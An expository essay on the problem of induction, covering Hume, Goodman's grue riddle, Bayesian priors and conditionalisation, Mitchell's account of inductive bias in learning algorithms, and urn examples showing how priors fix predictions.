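# The grue problem, priors and inductive bias: what decides how a learner generalises

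## What evidence leaves open, and the terms needed to say so

Induction is reasoning from cases that a learner has observed to cases that it has not. People do it when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them, and a spam filter does it when it sorts a message unlike any in its records. The evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion, so something else must explain which one the learner reaches. Philosophers know this difficulty best from the grue problem. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman pointed out that a run of green emeralds fits the rule that all emeralds are green no better than it fits a rule about an invented colour, grue. Bayesian statisticians meet the difficulty as the choice of a prior, and computer scientists as inductive bias. It remains to be settled how far these terms refer to the same thing.

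The formula 2ⁿ⁻¹, which doubles at every step, starts 1, 2, 4 and gives 8 as the fourth term. The formula (n² − n + 2)/2, which adds 1, then 2, then 3, has the same first three terms but gives 7 as the fourth. The first three terms therefore can't show which formula is right. A fourth term can distinguish these two, but many other formulas will still fit. If the fourth term is 8, for example, 2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits all four terms for any number c, because the added product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Its fifth term is 16 + 24c, which can be any number, depending on c. The same construction works however many terms are known.

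Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about unobserved cases. Eagle (2023) explains in *Probability and Inductive Logic* that deductive logic can exclude the hypotheses that contradict the evidence, but gives no reason to favour any of those that remain. In his example from the history of geology, ripple marks in a vertical rock face far from the sea are compatible with an ancient shallow sea and slow uplift, and also with some violent process that no longer operates. Geologists used more than deductive logic to choose between these explanations.

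The formula with the added product may be a cheat, but the data do not show that it is. *Inductive Inference*, a set of course notes from the University of Regina, has a plainer case. Three rows of data give (x, y, z) as (2, 3, 5), (4, 6, 10) and (5, 2, 7). One model is the equation x + y = z. Another is a list that stores the three rows and returns y = 1 for anything else. For x = 0 and z = 0, the equation gives y = 0 and the list gives y = 1. The notes mark the list as a likely case of overfitting, meaning that it reproduces the sample without capturing anything that carries over to new cases. Almost anyone would agree, but both models reproduce the three rows perfectly, so the agreement must rest on an inductive commitment, which is whatever makes a learner generalise one way rather than another when the evidence allows both.

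### Hume's problem and its two questions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in 1739 what inferences of this kind rest on. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. This seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that nobody can supply an argument for it. Pure reasoning cannot establish it, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous. Experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will conform to the past, which makes the argument circular. Hume attributed the habit of generalising to custom, a natural instinct that reasoning neither produces nor prevents, and he did not recommend that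 people give it up.

The question of what justifies generalising at all is easily confused with the question of which generalisation to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry *The Problem of Induction*, since replaced by Henderson's, calls the task of telling good inductions from bad the "characterization problem" and offers hope of only partial answers. Hume worked on this task too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, his *Treatise* contains rules for judging causes and effects, one of which is that the same cause always produces the same effect.

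Justifying induction would not settle which generalisation to make. Even if somebody proved the Uniformity Principle, the sequence 1, 2, 4 could still continue in more than one way, because "each term is double the last" and "each step is one larger than the last" both describe a uniform course of nature. The two rules differ in how later terms resemble earlier ones, and the principle does not specify which resemblance holds.

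Goodman thought philosophers could put the question of justification aside. As Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Goodman argued that people justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by their fit with the deductions people accept. He thought this circle was harmless and that the same was true of induction, so the remaining task was to state the rules of induction. Fit with accepted practice may not justify anything, since a community can be consistent in its mistakes. But that doubt is about justification, and a person can ask what made a learner expect 8 and not 7 without first answering Hume's challenge to induction.

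### Bayes' rule

The Bayesian approach represents opinions as probabilities and gives a rule for changing them. A hypothesis is any claim whose truth the learner wants to assess, such as "the sequence doubles". Its prior is the probability the learner assigns to it before seeing the evidence. Its likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, reasonably calls this term confusing. The "likelihood of a hypothesis" is a probability of the evidence, so a hypothesis can have a high likelihood while being very improbable. The posterior is the probability the learner assigns to the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account.

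For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the probability of H given E equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). Writing this out for two hypotheses and dividing one line by the other makes P(E) cancel, and what remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a medical test. There is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. After a positive result, the odds of sickness are therefore 3 to 4, and the probability is 3/7, or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who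 test positive are sick.

The calculation so far relates probabilities held at a single time. Conditionalisation is a further rule for changing them. After learning E, the learner's new probability of A should equal the old probability of A given E. Someone who reads the positive result and moves from 20% to 43% has conditionalised. Eagle notes that the rule allows large changes in what the learner believes outright but keeps the conditional probabilities fixed.

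Both formulas for the number sequence give 1, 2, 4 with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1 and their ratio is 1 to 1. The rule therefore leaves a learner's odds unchanged, whether they began at nine to one in favour of doubling or nine to one against. This result fits a view Henderson describes, on which empirical assumptions enter an inductive inference through the prior, and conditionalisation works like a logic, drawing out what the assumptions and observations jointly imply. The view is attractive, and much of what follows bears on whether it is right and how far it extends beyond learners who hold explicit probabilities.

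### What a learning algorithm has to assume

Most machine-learning programs are not built around an explicit prior over hypotheses. A learning algorithm takes in examples, called training data, and returns a rule for classifying or predicting new cases. In the simplest setting, each example pairs a case with the correct answer. The algorithm's hypothesis class is the set of rules or functions it can output.

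Mitchell (1997), in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his machine learning textbook, gives the example of Aldo, who enjoys his favourite water sport on some days and not on others. Six attributes describe each day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. The training data cover four days, all with a strong wind. Aldo enjoyed the three that were sunny and warm, but not the fourth, which was rainy and cold. The hypothesis class contains only rules that require particular values of some attributes and ignore the others, such as "sunny and warm". There are 973 distinct rules of this kind, but the 96 possible kinds of day can be divided into days Aldo enjoys and days he does not in 2⁹⁶ ways, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

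Six of the 973 rules fit all four days: "sunny", "warm", "sunny and warm", "sunny with strong wind", "warm with strong wind", and "sunny and warm with strong wind". For a new day that is sunny and warm with a strong wind, all six rules predict that Aldo will enjoy himself, whatever the humidity, water and forecast. If the new day is sunny but cold with a strong wind, two rules predict that he will enjoy himself and four predict that he won't.

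Mitchell compares three algorithms that handle such days differently. The rote learner stores the training examples and answers only for kinds of day it has stored. Candidate-Elimination keeps every rule in the class that fits the examples and answers only when those rules all agree, so it answers yes for the warm day and gives no answer for the cold one. Find-S keeps only the most specific rule that fits, which here requires sun, warmth and strong wind, so it answers no for the cold day.

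To say what separates such algorithms, Mitchell asks what one would have to add to the data to turn each answer into a deduction. Let L(x, D) be the answer that algorithm L gives for a new case x after training on data D. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every possible target rule, every training set drawn from it and every new case,

B, D and x together entail L(x, D).

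For the rote learner, B is empty, since its answers already follow from the data. For Candidate-Elimination, B is the single assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. If it is, and the data are correct, then the true rule is among those that fit the data. So when all the rules that fit agree on a case, their answer is correct. Find-S also assumes that every case is negative unless its other knowledge entails otherwise. Mitchell concedes in a footnote that this addition is a kind of default reasoning, so the word "deductively" applies to Find-S only in a slightly loose sense.

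The definition makes clear which assumptions an algorithm's conclusions depend on. If Aldo enjoys days that are sunny or cloudy, no rule in the class expresses that, and Candidate-Elimination's guarantee no longer holds. But the definition does not identify which part of the system is responsible for the assumptions. The program contains no statement that the true rule is in the class. Mitchell remarks that the bias in a sense "exists only in the eye of us beholders", who could replace the algorithm with a theorem prover and get the same outputs. Candidate-Elimination and Find-S had the same training data and the same 973 rules, but they treated the cold day differently because they differ in how they search the rules and use what they find. In 1995, Gordon and desJardins allowed for such differences by dividing biases into representational ones, which concern the language of the hypotheses,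 and procedural ones, which concern the search through them.

### Where the commitment might reside

For learners in general, human or mechanical, the candidates are these:

- The descriptive vocabulary, meaning the words or features in which the learner records its cases. Aldo's six attributes do not include the day of the week, so no algorithm using them could learn that he enjoys only Saturdays.
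- The hypothesis class. Leaving a rule out of it is what machine-learning researchers call restriction bias, as opposed to preference bias, which ranks the rules that are in it.
- The prior, or whatever plays its part in a learner that does not hold explicit probabilities.
- The updating rule. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence can part company if only one of them conditionalises.
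- The training procedure, as with Find-S and the cold day.
- Earlier data, which the learner took in before the examples at issue. Hume's custom belongs here, since it is the effect of past loaves.
- Facts about the domain, such as how somebody drew a sample.

Facts about the domain differ from the other entries because they lie outside the learner. The philosopher John Norton, whose position Eagle discusses, holds that these facts, not a universal schema, license an induction. His slogan is "All induction is local." Eagle shows the appeal of this idea with an urn that holds two red and two black balls, from which the first two draws are red. With these same observations, the third draw is equally likely to be red or black if the person drawing puts each ball back, but must be black if they don't.

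Eagle also adapts a case from the statistician I. J. Good in which a black crow is evidence against the claim that all crows are black. Suppose we are in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a billion other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. A bird is picked at random, and it is a black crow. The chance of that is about one in ten million in the first world and one in a thousand in the second, so by Bayes' rule the observation multiplies the odds in favour of the world with the white crow by about 10,000.

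Eagle accepts that background facts matter this much, but resists Norton's conclusion that there can be no general theory of evidence. He proposes treating support as a relation between evidence, hypothesis and a background standard. Whether or not he is right, facts about the domain help determine whether a generalisation succeeds. They explain why a learner made that generalisation only if they have influenced the learner, for example through earlier data or a designer who built them in.

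The other entries overlap as well. Leaving a hypothesis out of the class has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, because multiplying zero odds by any finite likelihood ratio still gives zero. The vocabulary limits which hypotheses the class can contain. The workable test is to change one of the seven, hold the others fixed as far as possible, and see whether the prediction for the unseen case changes. More than one of the seven may well change the prediction. The report applies this test to Goodman's emeralds, the urns, the three-bit rules, the neural networks and the language models to find which of the seven account for the learner's generalisation in each case.

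## Goodman's green and grue emeralds

In the early 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel set out to define confirmation by logical form alone, as logicians define valid deduction. The argument "All Fs are G, and this is an F, so this is G" is valid whatever F and G stand for. Hempel hoped that, roughly, an F that is also G would confirm the generalisation "All Fs are G", whatever the letters stand for. If that had worked, a learner could work out from the form of the evidence which predictions it supports.

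Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, objected to Hempel's definition of confirmation. Suppose somebody has drawn a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days up to and including VE Day, and every marble was red. We expect the next one to be red as well. Now let S mean "drawn by VE Day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles are S, so by Hempel's definition they also confirm that marble 100 will be S. But marble 100 is drawn after VE Day, so it is S only if it is not red. The same draws therefore confirm two incompatible predictions, although nobody would take them as a reason to expect a marble of another colour.

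The same problem arises without a date, as Goodman shows with "red and not marble 100, or marble 100 and not red", where the numbers only name the marbles. Keeping "red" and S out of the same language does not help either. Hempel and his colleagues required basic predicates to be logically independent, which would stop "red" and S from appearing together. But their theories equally allow a language that has S and lacks "red", and a learner who used it would count 99 red marbles as evidence that the next one is not red.

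The note also gives an example without a strange predicate. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 tosses we would be fairly sure that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If we list the tosses one by one as evidence, a third of them are red, and the theory Hempel developed with Paul Oppenheim gives the prediction a degree of confirmation of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15%. If we list them in threes, all 32 triples show the pattern and the degree is 1. The list of single tosses leaves out their order, but Goodman thinks it would be fatal to require the evidence to include everything observed. If the 96 colours came in no order at all, somebody who described them as one long pattern would have to give degree 1 to the hypothesis that the next 96 tosses repeat it exactly. A complete description would also include the date of every toss,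 so nothing in the future could repeat it.

### The definition of grue

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, his book of 1955, Goodman replaced the marbles with emeralds. Let t be some time still to come. An object is grue if somebody observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue, because all the examining took place before t. A learner who extends the green pattern predicts that emeralds first observed after t will be green, and one who extends the grue pattern predicts that they will be blue. (Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, points out that emeralds are green by definition, since the word means "green beryl", and then ignores this for the sake of tradition.)

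"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" have the same logical form, so logical form gives no reason to prefer either. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help, because each one is an instance of both generalisations. Waiting rules out only the versions of the grue hypothesis whose date has passed. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, sets the date at the start of 2020. Emeralds are still green, so that version is false, but versions with a date in 2030 or 2100 fit every observation so far.

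The choice of blue was arbitrary too. "Observed before t and green, or not observed before t and soluble in water" also applies to every emerald examined so far, and if we extend it to all emeralds, we predict that the rest will dissolve in water. Goodman claimed that without some test of which generalisations are lawlike, any data would confirm any prediction. He only illustrated the claim, but Becker (1977) gave an argument for it in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

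On Goodman's definition, a grue thing doesn't have to change colour, though people often take grue to be the colour of things that turn from green to blue at t. If all emeralds are grue, an emerald in a museum today stays green for ever, because somebody observed it before t. The emeralds that nobody observes before t are blue, and have been blue in the rock all along. Dorst adopts a different definition to avoid referring to observation. He counts a thing as grue at a given moment if it is green and the moment falls before the critical date, or blue and the moment falls after it. Something that stays grue in this sense does turn from green to blue. Both versions cause the same difficulty for Hempel, but some replies work against only one of them.

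### Green defined by grue

Most people's first complaint is that grue is artificial. Its definition mentions a time, and the definition of green does not. Goodman answered with a further predicate, bleen, which applies to things observed before t and blue, and to things not so observed and green. The four possible cases are these:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed before t** | grue | bleen |
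| **Not observed before t** | bleen | grue |

We read the table from the colours to the new words. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would read it the other way. For this speaker, a thing is green if it was observed before t and is grue, or was not observed before t and is bleen. It is blue if it was observed before t and is bleen, or was not observed before t and is grue. These definitions are correct, and they mention t as often as ours do. So if a predicate is disqualified because its definition mentions time, we must reject grue and the other speaker must reject green.

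Suppose two learners have seen the same emeralds and follow the same rule, "project your basic colour words". They differ only in their basic colour words, which are green and blue for one and grue and bleen for the other. The first predicts that emeralds first observed after t will be green, and the second predicts that they will be grue, and therefore blue. For learners of this kind, the inductive commitment is in the descriptive vocabulary.

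The argument shows that each pair of words can define the other, but not that the two pairs are alike in every respect. Most replies to Goodman look for a respect in which the pairs differ.

### Purely qualitative predicates

Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction. Richard Swinburne defended the idea in 1968 with a definition of "qualitative" that does not depend on which predicates are treated as basic. *Induction With and Without Natural Properties* (Thorn and Schurz, 2024) reports that, on his definition, a predicate is qualitative if we can find out whether it applies to a thing without knowing how the thing is related to any particular time, place, event or object. A person who has lost track of the date can still see that an emerald is green, but may be unable to tell whether it is grue.

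Goodman doubted that we can understand "qualitative" apart from our sense of which predicates behave well in induction. Even if he was wrong about that, the proposal excludes too much. "Born in France" refers to a particular place, yet a random sample of a group's members is a good basis for estimating how many of them were born there. Swinburne tried to allow such cases by giving qualitative predicates priority only when predictions conflict. Thorn and Schurz reply that this fails because somebody can always construct a grue-like rival to "born in France" that gives a conflicting prediction. Neither predicate is qualitative, so Swinburne's rule cannot rank them, and we can draw neither inference.

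The proposal also admits predicates it should exclude. Suppose that no two emeralds have the same mass, and that a jeweller has weighed all of hers. The predicate "has one of these masses, or is blue", with the masses written out, is qualitative, because she can apply it by weighing and looking at a stone, without knowing the date. It is true of every emerald she has. Since no other emerald has any of the listed masses, projecting the predicate means predicting that all the others are blue. Such examples, which Thorn and Schurz trace to Israel Scheffler's work of 1963, are a problem for other replies as well.

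### Entrenchment

Goodman concluded that green and grue differ in how people have used them. His solution compares hypotheses that have some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still unexamined. When two such hypotheses conflict, he prefers the one whose predicates are better entrenched, meaning that people have used them more in past predictions. Both of our hypotheses use "emerald", so the green hypothesis wins because "green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none. Dorst stresses that this record strictly belongs to the class of things rather than to the word, so a newly coined synonym for "green" would inherit it.

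The usual complaint about entrenchment is that it describes our practice without justifying it. If our ancestors had spoken of grue, we would have expected blue emeralds by the same rule. Goodman accepted something close to this, writing that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". This follows from his view that rules of induction need no justification beyond their fit with accepted practice.

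Dorst offers a defence that does not depend on that view. He finds it in Goodman's answer to Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein, who argued in 1960 that one can paint green with a single pigment, whereas grue takes two. Goodman replied that a painter could adopt black and white cross-hatching as the sign for grue and show it in a single picture. If Barker and Achinstein object that nobody paints like that, they are relying on custom, so they might as well rely on the custom of saying "green". Dorst thinks Goodman could answer almost any proposed criterion this way, since somebody can always give its words an unusual meaning. This argument may prove too much, since one could also reinterpret the words of a chemistry textbook, and nobody concludes from that that chemistry rests on linguistic custom.

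Dorst then applies the argument to entrenchment itself. To know which class is entrenched, we have to know which class people picked out when they said "green". Everything they have applied the word to so far was observed before t, so it was grue as well as green. Their past use fits both classes, so we would have to solve Goodman's problem for the word before we could use its history to solve the problem for emeralds. Dorst connects this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, it is unclear what makes it true that by "plus" they meant addition, and not a function that agrees with addition for those numbers and gives 5 for all others. Dorst argues that Goodman cannot answer this, given his own reasoning. Others may be able to answer it by appealing to shared human dispositions, for example, but Goodman rejected those as an explanation.

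Suppes's objection in *Learning and Projectibility* matters more for what makes a learner generalise. Much learning, in humans as well as animals, involves no language. A hungry animal has to decide which features of its surroundings will persist, and it has no history of word use to go by. Suppes repeats an anecdote about mules in the American South that had learned to plough up the weeds between rows of young crops. After the First World War, when the government wanted farmers to destroy surplus crops, nobody could teach these mules to plough up the crops themselves. Their earlier training had given them a firm inductive commitment, though they had no vocabulary.

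### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine's proposal covers learners without language. In Dorst's account, humans share an inborn sense of which things are similar, and natural selection has shaped that sense to match the groupings that matter in nature. Creatures that sorted the world in useless ways made worse predictions and left fewer descendants. On this view, an infant's commitment to green over grue comes from data that its ancestors encountered.

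Goodman replied that selection cannot have favoured green over grue, because the two will have been equally useful until t. He is right that selection cannot have favoured correct predictions about a time that has not arrived, but it could have favoured green for another reason. An eye that sorted things by grue would need some way to register the date or the object's history, and this machinery would use resources without bringing any benefit. This partly explains why animals respond to green, but it does not guarantee that green will serve them well after t.

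Goodman also replied that a disposition to pick out one class and not another needs some feature of the class to respond to. If there is such a feature, it is the criterion of projectibility, and the disposition adds nothing. This is a weak objection to Quine's explanation of how people come to project predicates, because a frog can respond to small moving objects whether or not anyone has defined what they have in common. It would be a serious objection if Quine had been trying to define which predicates are projectible.

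David Lewis, writing in the 1980s, located the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. He held that a few properties are perfectly natural and that others are more or less natural, depending on how simply they can be defined from those few. Green need only rank above grue. The ranking does not depend on anybody's language, so a person who grew up speaking of grue and thought it more natural than green would be mistaken. This answers the symmetry argument if the ranking exists. But Speaks (2008), in *The problem of grue*, asks how we could tell natural properties in general from the rest. Examining emeralds does not help, because those observed so far fit both predicates. A learner who has no access to the ranking also cannot be guided by it, so the ranking could make green the right choice without explaining why anybody chooses it.

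### The counterfactual condition

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that grue is a good predicate and that the fault is in how we apply it to this sample. A diner who has only seen red lobsters should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red, because she knows that hers were cooked and would not have been red otherwise. More generally, Jackson argued that if all the Fs in the evidence are G and also have a further property H, and we know that they would not have been G without being H, we should not conclude that all Fs are G.

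For the emeralds, H is "observed before t". If nobody had observed a sampled emerald before t, it would still have been green, since observing an emerald does not change its colour. So green passes. But the emerald would have been bleen rather than grue, because it would have been green and not observed before t, so we should not project grue. Speaks points out that on this approach, whether some evidence supports a generalisation depends partly on the learner's background beliefs. That seems correct, and the lobsters are a good example.

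The reply is open to attack because it relies on those background beliefs. It assumes we know that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it. Dorst considers the standard account, on which such a claim is true if the emerald is green in the most similar possible world where nobody observed it. People who speak of grue could have a different notion of similarity, on which the most similar world is one where the emerald stays grue and is therefore blue. We could appeal instead to long experience that looking at stones does not affect their colour, but that experience also consists of observed cases, and drawing this conclusion from it already means generalising in one way rather than another. Dorst adds that the condition does not help against his own version of grue, which does not mention observation, unless we already know that the grue hypothesis is false.

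Peter Godfrey-Smith (2003, 2011) and Jared Warren (2023) developed more sophisticated versions to meet earlier criticisms. Thorn and Schurz accept that some such condition is necessary but deny that any could be sufficient. The jeweller's emeralds would have had the same masses if she had never examined them, so "has one of these masses, or is blue" passes Jackson's test.

Warren tries to exclude such predicates by adding a second condition, similar to one Wolfgang Freitag proposed in 2016. This condition blocks a projection when our evidence for it depends on evidence that the objects have a property that we know only the sample has. We know that the emeralds are grue only because we know that they are green and were examined before t, and being examined before t is such a property.

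Thorn and Schurz answer with the case of Tamara, who has lost track of the date and can sort objects only by using a sensor that shows whether they are grue. The sensor shows that all the emeralds she examines are grue. She then learns the date, works out that she examined them all before t, and deduces that they are green. Her evidence that they are green therefore depends on when she examined them, unlike her evidence that they are grue. Freitag's and Warren's conditions both imply that she should project grue. But Thorn and Schurz think it obvious that she should expect the other emeralds to be green, as would anyone else who knew that the sampled ones were green.

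### Projecting properties that are not natural

Roberts suspects that the search for a defect in the predicate was a mistake from the start, and that induction can treat all predicates equally. Thorn and Schurz take a partly similar approach. They ask which properties a learner can project reliably when sampling is ideal, rather than looking for a general test of good predicates. Sampling is ideal when the sample is random and drawing it does not change anything's intrinsic properties, which are those a thing has regardless of how it is related to other things.

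In their simulations, a population contains 10,000 objects, some of which have a property G, and a random sample contains 100. On average, the share of Gs in the sample differs from the share in the population by slightly less than 0.04 when half the population is G, and by less when more or less than half is G. An object is G* if it is in the sample and G, or outside the sample and not G. If the whole population is G, then all 100 objects in the sample are G* and no others are, so the share of G*s is 100% in the sample but 1% in the population.

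G is reliable here because its members stay the same whichever objects are sampled. Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that G* would have been the reliable one if they had programmed the reverse, with G* fixed in advance and G varying with the sample. For real emeralds, they favour green over grue because they think green is intrinsic and grue is not. Someone with a grue-based vocabulary may deny this, but that would be a factual dispute, and Thorn and Schurz think common sense and science settle it in favour of green. They concede that both rest on earlier induction, which they don't try to defend against a sceptic. So the inference is reliable because of a fact about the domain, and a learner's confidence in that fact comes from earlier data.

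The simulations also show that G need not be a natural kind. Its members could be any objects, even ones picked at random or chosen to be as unlike one another as possible, and the sample would still reflect their share of the population, provided it was drawn independently of how they were chosen. This counts against the idea that only natural kinds support induction.

Naturalness does make some difference in small samples. Thorn and Schurz generated populations of a million objects, each with four measurable qualities, which clustered around eight prototypes. They compared two ways of dividing a population into eight categories. One cut it into equal slices along a single quality, ignoring the clusters. The other used a standard algorithm to group the sampled objects by overall similarity. In small samples, the similarity-based categories gave slightly more accurate estimates of how many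 objects in the population fell into each category, but this advantage faded as the samples grew. Thorn and Schurz suggest that even a slight advantage could matter to animals that must act on a few observations, which would support Quine's evolutionary story. But they built the clusters into the populations, so the result applies to worlds that have such clusters, and it concerns only the sizes of categories, not prediction in general.

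Even ideal sampling does not justify every inference we would like to make. Thorn and Schurz discuss a device, from a 2023 paper by Eric Johannesson, that takes any whole number from 0 to 1,000,000 and returns 0 or 1. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 inputs shows that it returns 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. Almost everyone would expect this pattern to continue, but another function agrees with all 1,000 results and gives the opposite answer for each of the remaining 999,001 inputs. Thorn and Schurz's rules permit neither projection, because each input number identifies its object, and a list of the sampled numbers works like the jeweller's list of masses. They hold that we may expect the even-odd pattern to continue only if we already have justified expectations about which functions the device is likely to compute, for instance as prior probabilities. The instruction "extend the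 observed pattern" cannot decide between the two functions, because each extends a pattern in the sample. The same is true of green and grue, so anyone who predicts the colour of the next emerald must have some other basis for choosing between them.

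## Two emeralds and an urn: how the prior fixes what is learned

A Bayesian who expects green emeralds and not blue ones has to get that expectation from the prior, because the emeralds examined before t favour neither hypothesis. Let E be the evidence that every emerald examined before t was green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both make E certain, so both likelihoods are 1. As with the two formulas for 1, 2, 4, the odds stay at the prior odds:

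P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, concludes that green emeralds can confirm the grue hypothesis as well as the green one, which Goodman denied. Suppose a learner starts with 10% for "all green", 0.1% for "all grue" and 20% for E. Conditionalising on E divides the first two numbers by the third, which gives 50% and 0.5%, so both hypotheses become five times as probable. Sober measures confirmation by the size of the rise. By that measure the green hypothesis gains more, 40 percentage points against 0.4, but only because it started higher.

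Sober is unhappy with the usual reasons for giving the green hypothesis a higher prior than the grue one. If a prior only reports how confident somebody feels, he regards it as autobiography. An objective prior would require some chance process that determined the colours of emeralds. He suggests that people favour green because they hold theories about the world, for instance that emeralds share a physical structure and that structure determines colour. But these theories also cover unexamined emeralds, so past observations alone cannot have established them.

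### Three priors for two emeralds

Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, considers a learner who will observe two emeralds in turn, each of them green or blue. The possible states are GG, GB, BG and BB. When t falls between the two observations, an emerald is grue if it is observed first and is green, or is observed second and is blue, and bleen otherwise. Both emeralds are grue in GB, both are bleen in BG, and GG and BB each contain one grue and one bleen emerald.

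The uniform prior gives every state probability 1/4. The colour prior gives 1/3 each to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each", and splits the last third between GB and BG. The grue prior does the same with grue and bleen in place of green and blue.

| | Uniform prior | Colour prior | Grue prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
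| Second green, given first green | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the first emerald is green, which rules out BG and BB. Conditionalisation sets their probabilities to zero and scales up those of GG and GB until they add to 1, keeping their ratio the same. The ratio of GG to GB is 1 to 1 under the uniform prior, 2 to 1 under the colour prior and 1 to 2 under the grue prior, which gives the last row of the table.

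All three columns use the same evidence and updating rule. They also use the same vocabulary, since each prior assigns probabilities to states described as green or blue. Every prior gives each emerald, considered on its own, a 1/2 probability of being green. The priors differ only in how strongly they connect the two colours, and that difference alone changes the prediction.

Vocabulary can still affect what these learners expect, but only through the prior that somebody constructs with it. The rule "Give every frequency the same weight" produces the colour prior for a speaker who counts greens, and the grue prior for one who counts grues. But a person who has never heard of grue and happens to assign 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 will also expect the second emerald to be blue.

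The disagreement grows with more emeralds. Neth notes that under the uniform prior, if the first 99 of 100 emeralds are green, the probability that the last is green is still 1/2. The colour prior gives probability 1/101 to each possible number of greens and divides it equally among the sequences with that number. Only one sequence has 100 greens, so it gets the full 1/101, while 100 sequences have 99 greens and must share the same amount. A run of 99 greens followed by another green is therefore 100 times as probable as 99 greens followed by a blue, and the learner expects green with probability 100/101. If t falls after the 99th emerald, the grue prior gives green a probability of only 1/101.

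The uniform prior also separates two things that are easy to run together. When the first emerald turns out green, GG rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so the generalisation "both are green" gains support. The prediction that the second is green gains none. Sober uses a case of this form against Goodman's assumption that confirming a generalisation and confirming its next instance go together. (His larger example, an urn of 1,000 balls filled from an evenly mixed source, needs a small repair. He puts each ball back after drawing it, so the same ball can come up again, and 250 green draws in a row would raise the probability of another to about 0.6. It stays at 1/2 only if the drawn balls are left out.)

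Neth points out that the grue prior for two emeralds is reasonable for someone who draws both stones from an urn and is 2/3 confident that the urn holds one green stone and one blue. If the first is green, this person should expect the second to be blue.

In every case the learner's response to a green emerald was settled before she saw it, because her policy for making predictions is, as Neth puts it, "already written into her prior". Schwarz makes a related point about ravens in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*. After 100 black ravens, the odds that the next is black rather than white are the prior odds of "101 black" against "100 black, then white". The probability calculus does not require the first sequence to be more probable. Someone who starts out confident of the second and conditionalises faithfully will expect the next raven to be white. Schwarz thinks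 that this person is irrational, and that coherence and conditionalisation alone cannot explain why.

### Three urns

*Inductive Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post, makes the same argument with an urn of ten balls, each red or white. We draw balls without putting them back, and the first three are red. The probability that the fourth is red depends on what we knew about how the balls got there:

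- Somebody put in five red balls and five white ones. Two of the remaining seven are red, so the probability is 2/7.
- Somebody picked a number p at random between 0 and 1, and then made each ball red with probability p. Averaged over p, the chance of three reds is ∫p³dp = 1/4 and the chance of four is ∫p⁴dp = 1/5. Dividing the second by the first gives 4/5.
- A monkey tossed in the balls, choosing red with probability 1/4 each time, independently of the others. The three red balls carry no information about the fourth, so the probability is 1/4.

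Before any draw, someone who knows the urn holds five red balls out of ten and someone who knows about the random p both give red a probability of 1/2. After three reds, the first person gives 2/7 and the second 4/5, so they must have started with more than the number 1/2. *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky's follow-up of the same year, reserves the word "prior" for the probabilities of all 1,024 possible color sequences of ten balls. For the first person, the sequences that start with three reds have a total probability of 1/12, and those that start with four have 1/42. For the second, the totals are 1/4 and 1/5. Each person's prediction for the fourth ball is the second total divided by the first.

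Yudkowsky proposes this prior over sequences as a more general account of inductive bias than Mitchell's set of assumptions. An assumption such as "the true rule is in the class" is either part of the bias or not, whereas a prior can favour one continuation over another by any amount. He adds, correctly, that a learner who gives every sequence the same probability never learns anything. But an uneven prior is not enough for learning either. In the monkey example, the prior favours white over red by three to one, yet the learner still learns nothing from the draws because the prior treats them as independent.

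A prior that favours some sequences must make others less probable. The random-p prior gives ten reds in a row a probability of 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 if all sequences were equally probable. But it gives strict alternation, RWRWRWRWRW, only 1/2,772, so a learner who saw that sequence would have predicted it better with no bias.

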